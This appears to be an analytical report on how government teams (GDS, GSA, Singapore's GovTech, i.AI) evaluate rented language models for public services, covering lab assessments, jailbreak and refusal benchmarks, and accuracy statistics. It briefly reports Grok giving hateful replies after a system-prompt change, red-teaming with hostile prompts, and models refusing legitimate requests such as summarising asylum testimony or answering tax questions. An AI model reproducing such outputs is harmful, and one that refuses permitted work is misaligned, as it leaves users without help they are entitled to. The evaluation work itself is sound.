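| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. But under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI vets the visiting staff and decides on any request for more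 access. The full, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, which seems right.

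### What comes with the rented model

All of this gives a government team evidence it could not have gathered itself. The team also benefits from the lab's refusal training, in which developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests. As a result, GOV.UK Chat also tends to decline these requests, without GDS having to do anything.

The results of the lab's misuse tests also apply fairly well to a simple tool. If a model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon, adding guidance on childcare will not change that. The results apply less well when the team adds new abilities, such as running software or searching sensitive records. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. According to EconoTimes, she said a better set of tools can even let a weaker model outperform a stronger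 one.

A team that rents a model is less certain to get the safeguards that run outside it. Anthropic has filters that block help with biological weapons, and had presumably tested them, but for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, it did not run them on its contractors' chats. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million. A government team should therefore ask which safeguards run on the service it is renting. GSA, for example, gets its models through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so it cannot assume that every filter on a lab's own chatbot also runs there.

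The lab's tests do not show whether the finished service answers correctly from GDS's own pages. The lab also cannot easily test whether the service treats GDS's users fairly, because that depends on who they are and how they write. For example, a general bias test might compare men's names with women's and miss that the service often misunderstands people who write in their second language.

The caution that a maker trains into its model can also do harm. Asylum interviews may contain accounts of torture, rape and bomb attacks. If a model declines to summarise such a passage, or tones it down, a lab testing for violent content might judge the model safe, but the caseworker would lose evidence that the applicant needs. The Home Office has to test for this with realistic transcripts.

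### When the lab replaces the model

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. A team can usually choose a fixed version so that the model does not change without warning, but labs eventually retire old versions. The team may also want to switch to a better or cheaper model. In August 2025 Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said a potentially better model was appearing "every week", according to FedScoop's *GSA AI chief*. The pace has probably picked up since. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

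When a team changes the model, some of the earlier evidence goes out of date and the rest still applies. For a tool like GOV.UK Chat, the effects would be roughly as follows.

| Earlier evidence | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| The lab's misuse tests | Out of date; the team needs the lab's results for the new model |
| Whether the search finds the right page | Still valid if the search system and its index stay the same |
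| Whether the router sorts questions correctly | Out of date if the new model does the sorting |
| Accuracy of the answers | Out of date, but the team can reuse the questions and the correct answers |
| Whether guardrails block bad answers | Uncertain, because the new model may word its answers differently |
| How well a person does the same task | Still valid; the team only has to retest the tool |

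The instructions can also stop working as intended when the model changes. A team may have spent months adjusting the wording until the old model cited pages properly and flagged questions it could not answer. The new model may follow the same wording too literally, or work with shorter instructions.

An average score can hide much of the change between an old model and a new one. Suppose the old model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one answers 920. The new model may have got 70 questions right that the old one got wrong, and 50 wrong that the old one got right. The team should read those 50, because they could include all the questions on disability benefits. The improvement might also be luck. A common check is to divide the difference between the two counts, 70 and 50, by the square root of their total, which gives (70 − 50) / √(70 + 50), or about 1.8. Statisticians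 usually look for a result of about 2 or more before they treat a difference as real.

If Claude Fable 5's safeguards send a request to a weaker model, the user gets an answer from a model the team may never have tested. Questions about childcare would rarely trigger this, but a small business's request for advice after a cyberattack might. A team that uses a model with such safeguards needs to find out how often this happens and test the weaker model too.

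Teams also have to retest when they change how they use a model, even if the model itself hasn't changed. UK AISI lists web search, links to other software, extra training and longer inputs as changes that could justify new tests.

### How GSA admits a model to USAi

GSA's USAi platform offers many models, and GSA puts each one through three evaluations before agencies can try it, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. The evaluations cover how well the model answers questions, how it stands up to red-teaming, and its safety, such as whether it produces hate speech. Agency administrators can then see the results and compare models by cost, speed, ease of use and sensitivity to bias.

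Grok was an early test of this process. In July 2025 it produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies after someone apparently added a line to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The line told Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims. Whitman explained GSA's response in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. Testers would run the model with no system prompt to see its default behaviour, then with a normal one, and finally with a negative one meant to bring out bad behaviour.

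This design is sensible because a few words in the instructions can undo a good result. A government team writes its own system prompt, so it could make a model less safe by accident, for example by telling it to be frank and never refuse a citizen. Comparing the three conditions helps separate faults in the model from faults in the instructions. The comparison cannot cover every prompt that agencies will write, so they still need to test their own.

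GSA's practice of approving models in "families" is harder to defend. Whitman said that the agency would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and then ask its safety board whether the family met the board's standards. Reviewing versions together saves time, and versions from one company often behave alike, but an upgrade can still make a model worse in some respect. USAi launched in August 2025 without Grok, which was still under review a month later. Grok is now one of the two models behind America.gov. If the officials responsible for that site relied on the 2025 review, they would still have needed to test the version they used.

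David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, explained in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* that GSA's results are only a baseline for the agencies that then decide on a particular use. Each agency gets its own copy of USAi, and GSA cannot see data on how other agencies' staff use it. This protects confidential work, but GSA might not learn of a fault that appeared in several agencies unless they reported it.

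Outsiders also know little about what the tests contain. GSA's spokespeople did not answer when FedScoop asked whether the agency was checking for misinformation. GovTech has been much more open about its method.

### Singapore's Responsible AI Bench

GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* is a public set of tests for models that Singapore's agencies might use. By August 2026 it covered 79 models and eight guardrails. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, whether the model indicates when it lacks an answer, and whether it treats people differently based on their apparent gender or ethnicity.

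The refusal test gives each model 50 hostile prompts across four settings: a general assistant facing jailbreak attempts, a physics tutor asked about improvised weapons, a careers adviser asked to write a fake job offer, and a writer of job descriptions given criteria that breach Singapore's fair employment guidelines. The prompts come from RabakBench, which draws on red-teaming and on online forums written in Singlish (Singapore's informal English). Another model classifies each response by whether it rejects the request, redirects it somewhere safe or complies. The refusal rate, which is the share of responses that reject or redirect, averages 87%.

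The second measure suits any tool that uses RAG. GovTech took 331 questions and answers from four government policy documents. It removes the answer to one question from the material, asks that question and checks whether the model replies that it doesn't know. For example, if the removed line says that an application takes ten working days, a model that still answers "ten days", or makes up another figure, has gone beyond its source. In some tests the model gets all the remaining material, while in others it gets only the passages a search finds, which may look relevant without containing the answer. Here the average score is just 58%, with a range of 24% to 70% on the published leaderboard.

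To measure fairness, GovTech has each model write testimonials for 3,520 imaginary students. The profiles are identical except for names that suggest a gender and one of four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian. Software scores each testimonial for warmth and formality, and counts adjectives that fit common stereotypes, such as those about leadership or concern for others. GovTech then fits a regression, which in simplified form is:

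score = a + b₁(gender) + b₂(Malay) + b₃(Indian) + b₄(Eurasian) + error

Each coefficient b estimates how much the score changes with that characteristic when everything else stays the same. Chinese students are the comparison group in this version. The disparity is the largest b that is statistically significant, so lower is better. The average disparity is 0.275, and the worst model on the leaderboard has a disparity of 0.92.

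GovTech is right to keep the three results separate. One model on the leaderboard refuses 89% of the harmful requests but scores only 24% for indicating when it has no answer. Another has the lowest refusal rate, 76%, but one of the best scores on the no-answer test, 69%. The second model with a strong guardrail would probably suit GOV.UK Chat better, since a guardrail can block harmful requests more easily than it can detect a plausible made-up answer.

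The bench also includes an upgrade that made a model worse on one measure. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus appears to have a refusal rate of 92%, whereas the newer Qwen3.7 Plus has a rate of 84%. An agency that had approved "Qwen3" as a family could easily have missed this drop. Some models score 93% or 95%, which 50 single answers could not produce, so GovTech probably uses 50 prompts in each of the four settings, or 200 answers in all. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.92 × 0.08/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200), or about 3.2 percentage points, so the true drop is likely between 2 and 14 points.

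The score bands rank models against each other, so a place in the top third doesn't mean a model is good enough for a team's service. A refusal rate of 88% puts a model in the top third, even though it complied with about one harmful request in eight. On missing answers, 61% is enough for the top third. An unchanged model could also drop a band if better models are added to the list.

A model can also score well on these measures by being too cautious to be useful. A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests. One that always said "I don't know" would presumably do very well on the second measure, since GovTech has removed every answer, and one that wrote the same bland testimonial for everyone would show no disparity. Teams therefore also need to test whether a model helps with ordinary questions. The fairness test covers only testimonials, so a model could pass it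 and still give worse advice to people who write in Singlish. Even so, GovTech's prompts reflect local speech and employment rules, which a lab in San Francisco would have little reason to test in such detail.

### What governments take on trust

No comparable government test covers the dangers that the labs worry about most. One problem is that ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of attempts. If a tester sees no failures in n independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 200 clean answers, a failure rate of 1.5% is still possible. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a team would need about three million realistic attempts without a failure. Labs have the same problem, which is partly why they study what a model can do as well as how often it misbehaves.

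A government digital team also lacks the specialists to assess these risks itself. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, spent two months on a trial review of Anthropic's February assessment of chemical and biological risks. It read the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions, according to 春夏冬. SecureBio agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk from new ones. GDS could not repeat that work each time it considered a new model, and it would make little sense for every department to try.

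Britain's AI Security Institute has such specialists. But it warned in 2024 that the science was too new for its evaluations to certify a system as safe, so a department would be wrong to treat the institute's involvement as certification.

For catastrophic misuse, government teams mostly trust the labs, with some support from outside evaluators. That trust is reasonable for a childcare chatbot, which adds little to the danger of a model that anyone can already pay to use, but it should not automatically extend to the next model. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's view that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. A more capable model could remove the main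 reason for reassurance while the department's paperwork stayed the same. Anthropic's August report covered only the period up to 15 July, so a team that adopts a later model needs evidence about that model before it signs.

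## How accurate an answer must be before the public sees it

GDS has to test for itself whether GOV.UK Chat gives a pensioner the right income limit, because even good evidence about a model cannot show this. GDS has published its criteria and main results, but not the score the tool had to reach.

### Six criteria

In its account of building the tool, the Government Digital Service lists six criteria for a good answer.

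| Criterion | What it requires | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer follows the GOV.UK text that the search found | None |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the tool handles out-of-scope questions correctly | 88% of in-scope questions get an answer |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | 90%, apparently combined with completeness |
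| Factual completeness | The answer includes all the necessary details | 90%, apparently combined with accuracy |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | None for consistency |
| Reputational safety | The tool avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | All 508 jailbreak attempts in the pilots failed |

The results come from Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), which reports on two public pilots.

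An answer is grounded if it matches the page the search retrieved, but it will still be wrong if the search retrieved the wrong page. An answer can also be accurate without being grounded, when the model takes the right figure from its training data instead of the page. That figure may be wrong after the next Budget.

### How GDS marks an answer

GDS needs a ground-truth dataset, a set of test questions with agreed answers, to check the tool's answers against. The tool's official public record, Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, describes test sets that pair users' questions with an "ideal answer", and others that pair questions with the correct route through the tool. GDS has not made these sets public.

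A second model can then score the tool's answers against the ideal ones, a method that engineers call LLM-as-a-judge. GDS's judge measures relevancy and groundedness, along with two quantities that usually take this form:

- precision = correct facts in the tool's answer / all facts in the tool's answer
- recall = facts from the ideal answer that the tool included / all facts in the ideal answer

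Suppose someone asks whether she must repay a heating payment. The ideal answer contains five facts, and the tool gives four of them and adds nothing false. Precision is 4/4, or 1, and recall is 4/5, or 0.8. The F1 score, a common way to combine the two, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.89 here. The answer can score this high even if the fact it leaves out is that income other than her pension also counts.

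Automatic scoring lets the team rerun the whole test after every change. Even a judge that scores answers too high can show which of two versions is better, as long as it inflates both scores equally. Its scores are much less suitable for telling the public how accurate the tool is, so content designers and subject experts from GDS and other departments also read and score real conversations. They can notice problems that nobody anticipated when writing the ideal answers.

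Teams can also use expert marks to correct the judge's score. Suppose the judge passes 90% of answers, and experts who re-mark a sample find that the judge passed 98% of the good answers and 50% of the flawed ones. The true accuracy is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or about 83%.

GDS uses both experts and automated tools to assess accuracy, but it has not published how many marks came from each or how often they agreed. It has also not named the model it uses as a judge, which matters because a model may favour answers from its own family. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for general-purpose models by researchers at Google, gives more detail about its judging. Two models from different companies classified the causes of wrong answers and agreed 84% of the time. That is somewhat reassuring, but two models can make the same mistakes, and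 GDS would learn more by comparing its judge with its experts.

### What 90% means

GDS's earliest accuracy score was 76% and its latest is 90%. GDS credits its data scientists and better models for the increase. It does not say whether both scores come from the same questions, so part of the increase could reflect an easier test.

Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard that GOV.UK applies to its published content. Many of the answers rated inaccurate covered only part of the question. Some of those gaps are probably harmless, so 90% accuracy does not mean that one answer in ten is false.

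The accuracy score also has to be read with the answer rate. For 1,000 questions that GOV.UK guidance covers, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Result | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1,000 × 12% | 120 |
| Flawed answer | 880 × 10% | 88 |
| Fully accurate answer | 880 × 90% | 792 |

GDS almost certainly measured accuracy only on the questions that the tool answered, because a tool that answers 88% of questions could not answer 90% of all questions correctly. If so, about one question in five goes without a fully accurate answer, roughly twice the 10% implied by the accuracy figure alone.

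A team could raise its accuracy score by making the tool decline more questions. Suppose GDS adjusted the tool to decline another 60 of those questions, 40 of which would have received flawed answers and 20 accurate ones. The tool would now answer 820 questions and get 772 right, so accuracy would rise to 94%. Whether that is an improvement, despite the loss of 20 accurate answers, depends on how much harm the flawed answers do.

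Most of the recent evidence comes from the app pilot, in which GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure comes from that review, its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,338), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure for similar users and questions is probably between 88% and 92%. That margin doesn't account for differences between the testers and the public. The 641 testers joined through TestFlight, Apple's system for trying out unfinished apps, and people who own an iPhone and volunteer to test software may ask clearer questions than the public does.

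The sample is also too small to show much about accuracy on individual topics. If 100 of the answers were about benefits, the margin of error for benefits alone would be about 6 percentage points. GDS reports one figure "across all topics" with no breakdown, so a weak topic could go unnoticed. If 30% of the questions were about tax and the tool got 80% of those right, it could still average 90% by getting 94% of the rest right.

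That possibility matters because tax is one of the three subjects people ask about most, along with benefits and driving and transport, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The tool received more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks before its official launch in May 2026. If all were in scope, about 1,300 would have received flawed answers at the pilot's rates. GDS said performance had stayed at the pilot's level but gave no new figures.

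### Invention, omission and refusal

A flawed answer can contain something false or leave out something true, and the 90% figure does not distinguish between them.

Hallucination is the fault that people associate most with LLMs. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports a few cases in GDS's first pilot, mostly when users asked ambiguous or inappropriate questions. That version used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Retrieval makes hallucination less likely.

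Omission is harder to prevent because every sentence in the answer can be true. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked GOV.UK Chat whether a pensioner with a pension of £33,000 had to repay her heating payment, and the tool replied that she did not (*The new GOV.UK chatbot*, 2026). But the rule depends on total taxable income, and the limit is £35,000. A pensioner who also earns £3,000 a year from a part-time job would have a taxable income of £36,000 and have to repay the money, perhaps after spending it.

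The tool then suggested checking whether her income was over the limit and linked to the right page, but that helps only if she reads past the "No". A better answer would start with the condition: "Not if your total taxable income is £35,000 or less." GDS has enabled the tool to ask clarifying questions, so it could also have asked whether she had any other income.

A childcare question that The Times reported shows the same weakness. According to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, the user asked what would happen to tax-free childcare if an income of £99,000 rose by £1,000. The tool replied that the parent would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them. In fact, parents lose eligibility if their income exceeds £100,000. This parent would be exactly at the limit, so the tool's conclusion might have been right, but a few pounds of bank interest would make it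 wrong.

Some answers are wrong in a more basic way. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked whether giving a house to a sister would lead to capital gains tax, and the tool said it would not. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due. The model may have applied the more generous rule for gifts between spouses. The group found the tool less accurate on tax than GDS's 90% figure, but acknowledged that its own sample was much smaller. Its tests can identify certain faults but can't establish how common they are.

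Some gaps in a tool's answers come from its sources, and a better model would not fix them. For example, GOV.UK Chat does not use the manuals in which HMRC, the tax authority, explains the rules in detail, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

The third outcome is a refusal. When a writer for the consumer group Which? asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate, the tool repeatedly declined to answer, even after the writer reworded the question. This is frustrating, but the user at least knows she has no answer and can look elsewhere. GDS considers no answer, or a partial answer with its limits stated, better than misleading information. That is the right priority for benefits and tax, although refusals do the most harm to people who cannot easily search the website.

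Which? also found that an answer about rental income left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords. When the writer asked about those rules directly, the tool explained them well. So a landlord had to know about the rules already to get that explanation.

User ratings are unlikely to reveal these omissions, because a pensioner who is told she can keep her heating payment has every reason to be satisfied, even if the answer leaves something out. In GDS's survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 people whose responses GDS analysed, so the margins of error would be about 13 or 14 points.

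She would also bear the cost of the mistake. Which? explains that users remain responsible for their own tax, and that HMRC is bound by its wrong advice only under narrow conditions, one of which is that relying on the advice was reasonable. Because the app keeps telling people to check its answers, Which? thinks a user is unlikely to overturn a penalty by blaming the chatbot. The warnings are sensible, but they leave the risk with users, who are the least able to spot an error.

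### What to compare it with

Whether 90% is good depends on where people would otherwise get their answers. Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times that the tool was "much more accurate than the human context", as Public Sector Network reported. GDS's published results don't support this, as they include no test in which human advisers answered the same questions under the same marking rules. The tool's public record also states that there was no comparable earlier process. The UK government's announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, mentions research suggesting that the tool could answer up to half of callers' questions, but this doesn't show how well it would answer them.

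Murray could still be right, since call centres can be very inaccurate. Auditors in Canada made 167 test calls to the country's tax agency in 2025, asking general questions, and the results were poor (Auditor General of Canada, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, 2025).

| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business tax | 54% | 31% |

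Callers also waited about 33 minutes on average to reach an agent, whereas GOV.UK Chat answers in 10.7 seconds. The completeness column is the fairer comparison with GDS's strict standard. But the agents were Canadians answering questions about Canada, and a British helpline might do much better. Advisers can also look up a caller's records or pass a difficult case to a colleague, which a test of general questions does not measure.

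The Canadian agency has its own chatbot, Charlie. Charlie's older, rule-based version gave correct information about a third of the time, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that it answered two of six questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five of six. It also reports that a new generative version scored about 90% before release. Six questions are too few to rank the tools, and the Canadian 90% may not mean the same thing as the British 90%.

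The most natural comparison for GOV.UK Chat is the site's search box, which its users already have. GDS found the tool faster and easier than browsing the site, and "comparable" to searching it. The two make different kinds of mistakes, because search may list the wrong pages but leaves the user to interpret them, whereas the chatbot interprets them for her. A fair test would give the same problems to one group using the chatbot and another using search, then count how many people in each reached the right conclusion. GDS has the method, since its web pilot included 99 usability tests with five timed tasks in each, but it has not published a comparison of how many people got the right answer.

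GDS says its tool scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it gives no figures and does not name the assistants. The best public evidence on general-purpose models is *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), from the Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research organisation, and its American partners. The researchers had a model write 22,066 questions and answers from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. The questions imitated the style of real ones in online forums, and the imaginary person asking them varied. The researchers then tested 11 models on up to 7,355 of the questions.

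A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the expected answer. It was also one of the 11 models under test, so its own answers were among those it scored. Average scores, on a variant of F1, ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, and medians ranged from 0.86 to 0.96. ChatGPT 5.2, for example, had a median of 0.96, so half of its answers were nearly perfect by this measure, but a minority scored low enough to pull its average down to 0.81.

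The Open Data Institute gives examples of the bad answers. Qwen3-32B wrongly told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland. Another model misstated who can get Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died.

The models almost never replied that they could not answer. The highest rate was 1.4% in the main test, while GOV.UK Chat leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. When the researchers showed the models three examples of the style they wanted, six models gave shorter answers, and five of those six scored lower. The drops were mostly small, but they matter to GDS because its own style also calls for brief answers, and shorter answers can leave out exceptions.

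The ODI's scoring can hide omissions because it doesn't check that a model's claims cover every fact in the expected answer. It calculates recall as the number of supported claims in the model's answer divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the expected answer has five facts, one of which is an exception, and a model makes ten supported claims that repeat or subdivide the other four. Its recall is min(10/5, 1), or 1, even though it omits the exception.

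These results support GDS's decision to build around its own guidance instead of relying on what a model learned in training. They cannot confirm GDS's claim about consumer assistants, because Majithia and colleagues tested the models without access to GOV.UK and the labs have since released much stronger ones.

### Right once or right every time

The labs' benchmarks mostly measure general abilities, such as solving hard problems in mathematics or programming. They help GDS choose a model, but a high mathematics score is weak evidence that the finished tool will mention the £35,000 limit. GDS's tests are better suited to deciding whether to release the tool because they use real questions about GDS's own pages.

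GDS could still borrow a method from Kelly and colleagues, who tested whether models are right consistently. Their benchmark has 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The average for the same five models was 86%.

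If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on certain questions. Across the 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

GOV.UK Chat's 90% accuracy could mean that it gets the same tenth of questions wrong every time, or that it has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question. In the first case, GDS can find the topics where it fails and work on them. In the second, two pensioners with identical incomes may receive different answers to the same question, and only 66% of questions would get four right answers in a row (0.9⁴). GDS could find out which is true by asking each test question several times and in several wordings. It lists reliability among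 its criteria, so it may already do this, but it has not published the results.

The 86% does not predict how GOV.UK Chat will perform, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, which is irrelevant to a text service. On text alone, the nine best models still ranged from 83% to 97% on the consistency measure.

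Chatbots can also be inconsistent when answering ordinary questions about public life. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were reliable, but some changed in substance from one day to the next. Others presented outdated rules as current, or gave the rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

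### No published pass mark

GDS has not published the accuracy that GOV.UK Chat had to reach before release. Neither its posts on the pilots and launch nor the tool's public record gives a minimum score. After the first pilot, GDS said that the answers fell short of the "highest level of accuracy" that a site like GOV.UK needs, which it did not quantify. Two years later, it said that the pilots had made it confident enough to open the tool to more people. GDS may have an internal threshold, but outsiders cannot tell whether it set a standard in advance and met it, or decided that 90% was good enough after seeing the result.

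The labs' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but they don't set a pass mark for accuracy on topics such as pensions. According to the tool's public record, it beats "industry standards" on accuracy, but the record does not identify those standards. GDS has reason to hold itself to a higher standard than a consumer chatbot. In its first pilot, some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The official launch announcement then promised "clear, reliable answers", which is unlikely to have made users more cautious.

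One pass mark for the whole tool would be too crude. GDS could require higher accuracy on benefits, tax and visas than on questions where a mistake would do little harm, and it could fail any answer that leaves out an exception, even if the rest is correct. It would also need enough test questions in each subject. For example, to be reasonably sure that the true accuracy on benefits was above 90%, GDS would need about 95 correct answers out of 100, because the margin of error at that score is about 4 points.

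## Showing that a tool does as well as a person

GDS has not published a pass mark for GOV.UK Chat, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published one for Consult, i.AI's tool for sorting replies to public consultations. DWP's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) counted Consult as good enough if people agreed with it at least as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible standard for a task with no official right answers, but it was easier to meet because the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own.

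### How Consult works

The government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. Officials or contractors usually read a sample, agree on a list of common themes, and then go through all the replies and note which themes each one raises. Consult divides the work into three steps:

1. Theme generation: ThemeFinder, the open-source package behind Consult, goes through all the replies to a question and proposes a list of themes.
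2. Sign-off: the policy team adds, merges, rewords or removes themes until it approves the list.
3. Mapping: an LLM assigns one or more of the approved themes to each reply.

Suppose a man with a bad back tells DWP that he would try a part-time job if he could return to his benefits should it go wrong. He adds that his last employer refused to buy him a suitable chair. Consult might assign his reply to two of the themes that DWP reported, "Safety Net for Employment Trials" and "Employer Accountability for Disabled Workers". A dashboard then shows officials how common each theme is and lets them read the replies assigned to it.

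### How i.AI measures agreement

i.AI compares two sets of themes with an F1 score. The formula is the same as in the heating payment example, but it counts themes instead of facts. If Consult assigns themes A and B, and a reviewer chooses A, B and C:

- precision = 2/2 = 1, because the reviewer accepted both of Consult's themes
- recall = 2/3, because Consult found two of the reviewer's three themes
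- F1 = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

i.AI scores each answer separately and then takes the average, so a long answer with many themes counts no more than a short one. It leaves out answers with no themes, because F1 is undefined for them and counting them as perfect matches would have flattered Consult.

The calculation treats the reviewer as correct. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) acknowledges that this is only a convention, because deciding which themes an answer raises is often subjective. So i.AI also measured how well two reviewers agreed.

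### The DWP and Scottish evaluations

DWP's consultation on disability benefits and employment support ran from March to June 2025. i.AI tested Consult on a sample of the replies to help the department decide whether to use the tool on all of them. Reviewers saw each answer with Consult's themes already ticked and changed the ticks if they disagreed.

In the first phase of the evaluation, two reviewers independently checked the same 1,000 answers to each of the 17 questions. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and in the second phase a single reviewer checked up to 5,000 answers per question. Altogether, 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers.

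The Scottish Government had already tried Consult on a smaller consultation, about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes that trial, in which six expert reviewers divided the answers between them.

| Measure | DWP, August 2025 | Scotland, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, Consult against a reviewer | 0.816 | 0.76 |
| F1, one reviewer against another | 0.710 | Not measured |
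| Reviewer left Consult's themes unchanged | 73% | 60% |
| Two reviewers chose identical themes | 65% | Not measured |
| Reviewer marked a point outside the listed themes | 4.5% | 14% |
| Median time per review | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

i.AI concluded from the DWP results that Consult's mapping was, at minimum, as good as a human process. DWP then told Parliament that Consult had performed "at least as well as humans". The sample was certainly large enough, since the 95% confidence interval for Consult's F1 score runs only from 0.813 to 0.818. But a large sample cannot correct for a bias in how the reviewers worked.

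i.AI also checked whether the reviewers' changes affected the order of the themes, since ministers are more likely to remember the main complaints than the exact counts. In the DWP consultation, the average theme moved by half a place and only 4 of 140 moved by more than two. This is reassuring, although the reviewers' ranking also started from Consult's answers. In Scotland, the reviewers' changes reversed the top two themes on one question. Consult had counted 318 answers for theme A and 277 for theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

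The DWP ranking test left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, because small changes in their counts can change their rank a lot. That is reasonable for a ranking, but the importance of a point in a consultation doesn't depend only on how many people make it. If three people point out that a new rule would cut off patients who are in hospital, their point may matter more than a complaint that thousands share.

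### Why the human score came out lower

Two reviewers can agree with each other in two ways, either by both keeping Consult's themes or by both making the same change. Consult agrees with a reviewer whenever that reviewer keeps its themes, whatever the other reviewer does. In terms of probabilities:

- agreement between the reviewers = P(both keep) + P(both make the same change)
- Consult's agreement with reviewer 1 = P(both keep) + P(only reviewer 1 keeps)

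So people can do better than Consult only if two reviewers make the same change more often than one changes an answer that the other keeps. This is hard when each reviewer can add or remove any theme on a long list.

If two reviewers each independently keep Consult's themes 73% of the time and never make the same change, each agrees with Consult 73% of the time but with the other reviewer only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). These figures would be the same whether Consult's themes were perfect and every change was a careless mistake, or the themes were poor and the reviewers were too rushed to correct most of them.

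Reviewers actually agreed 65% of the time, so the assumptions behind the 53% do not hold exactly. Reviewers probably tend to leave the themes unchanged on the same easy answers and to make the same correction when a mistake is obvious. Seeing the same boxes already ticked also makes two reviewers more likely to agree, and they might have agreed less than 65% of the time if they had started with no boxes ticked. The design therefore probably raises both scores, but it raises Consult's more because every review starts from Consult's answer.

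Figures from another consultation show the effect in practice. In 2025 i.AI tested Consult for the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The Incubator for AI's *Insights* reports that two groups of reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% and 69% of answers, and that at least one group did so for 83%. Both groups must have kept Consult's themes for about 50% of answers (64 + 69 − 83). The groups agreed with each other on 55% of answers, so they made the same change on only about 5%.

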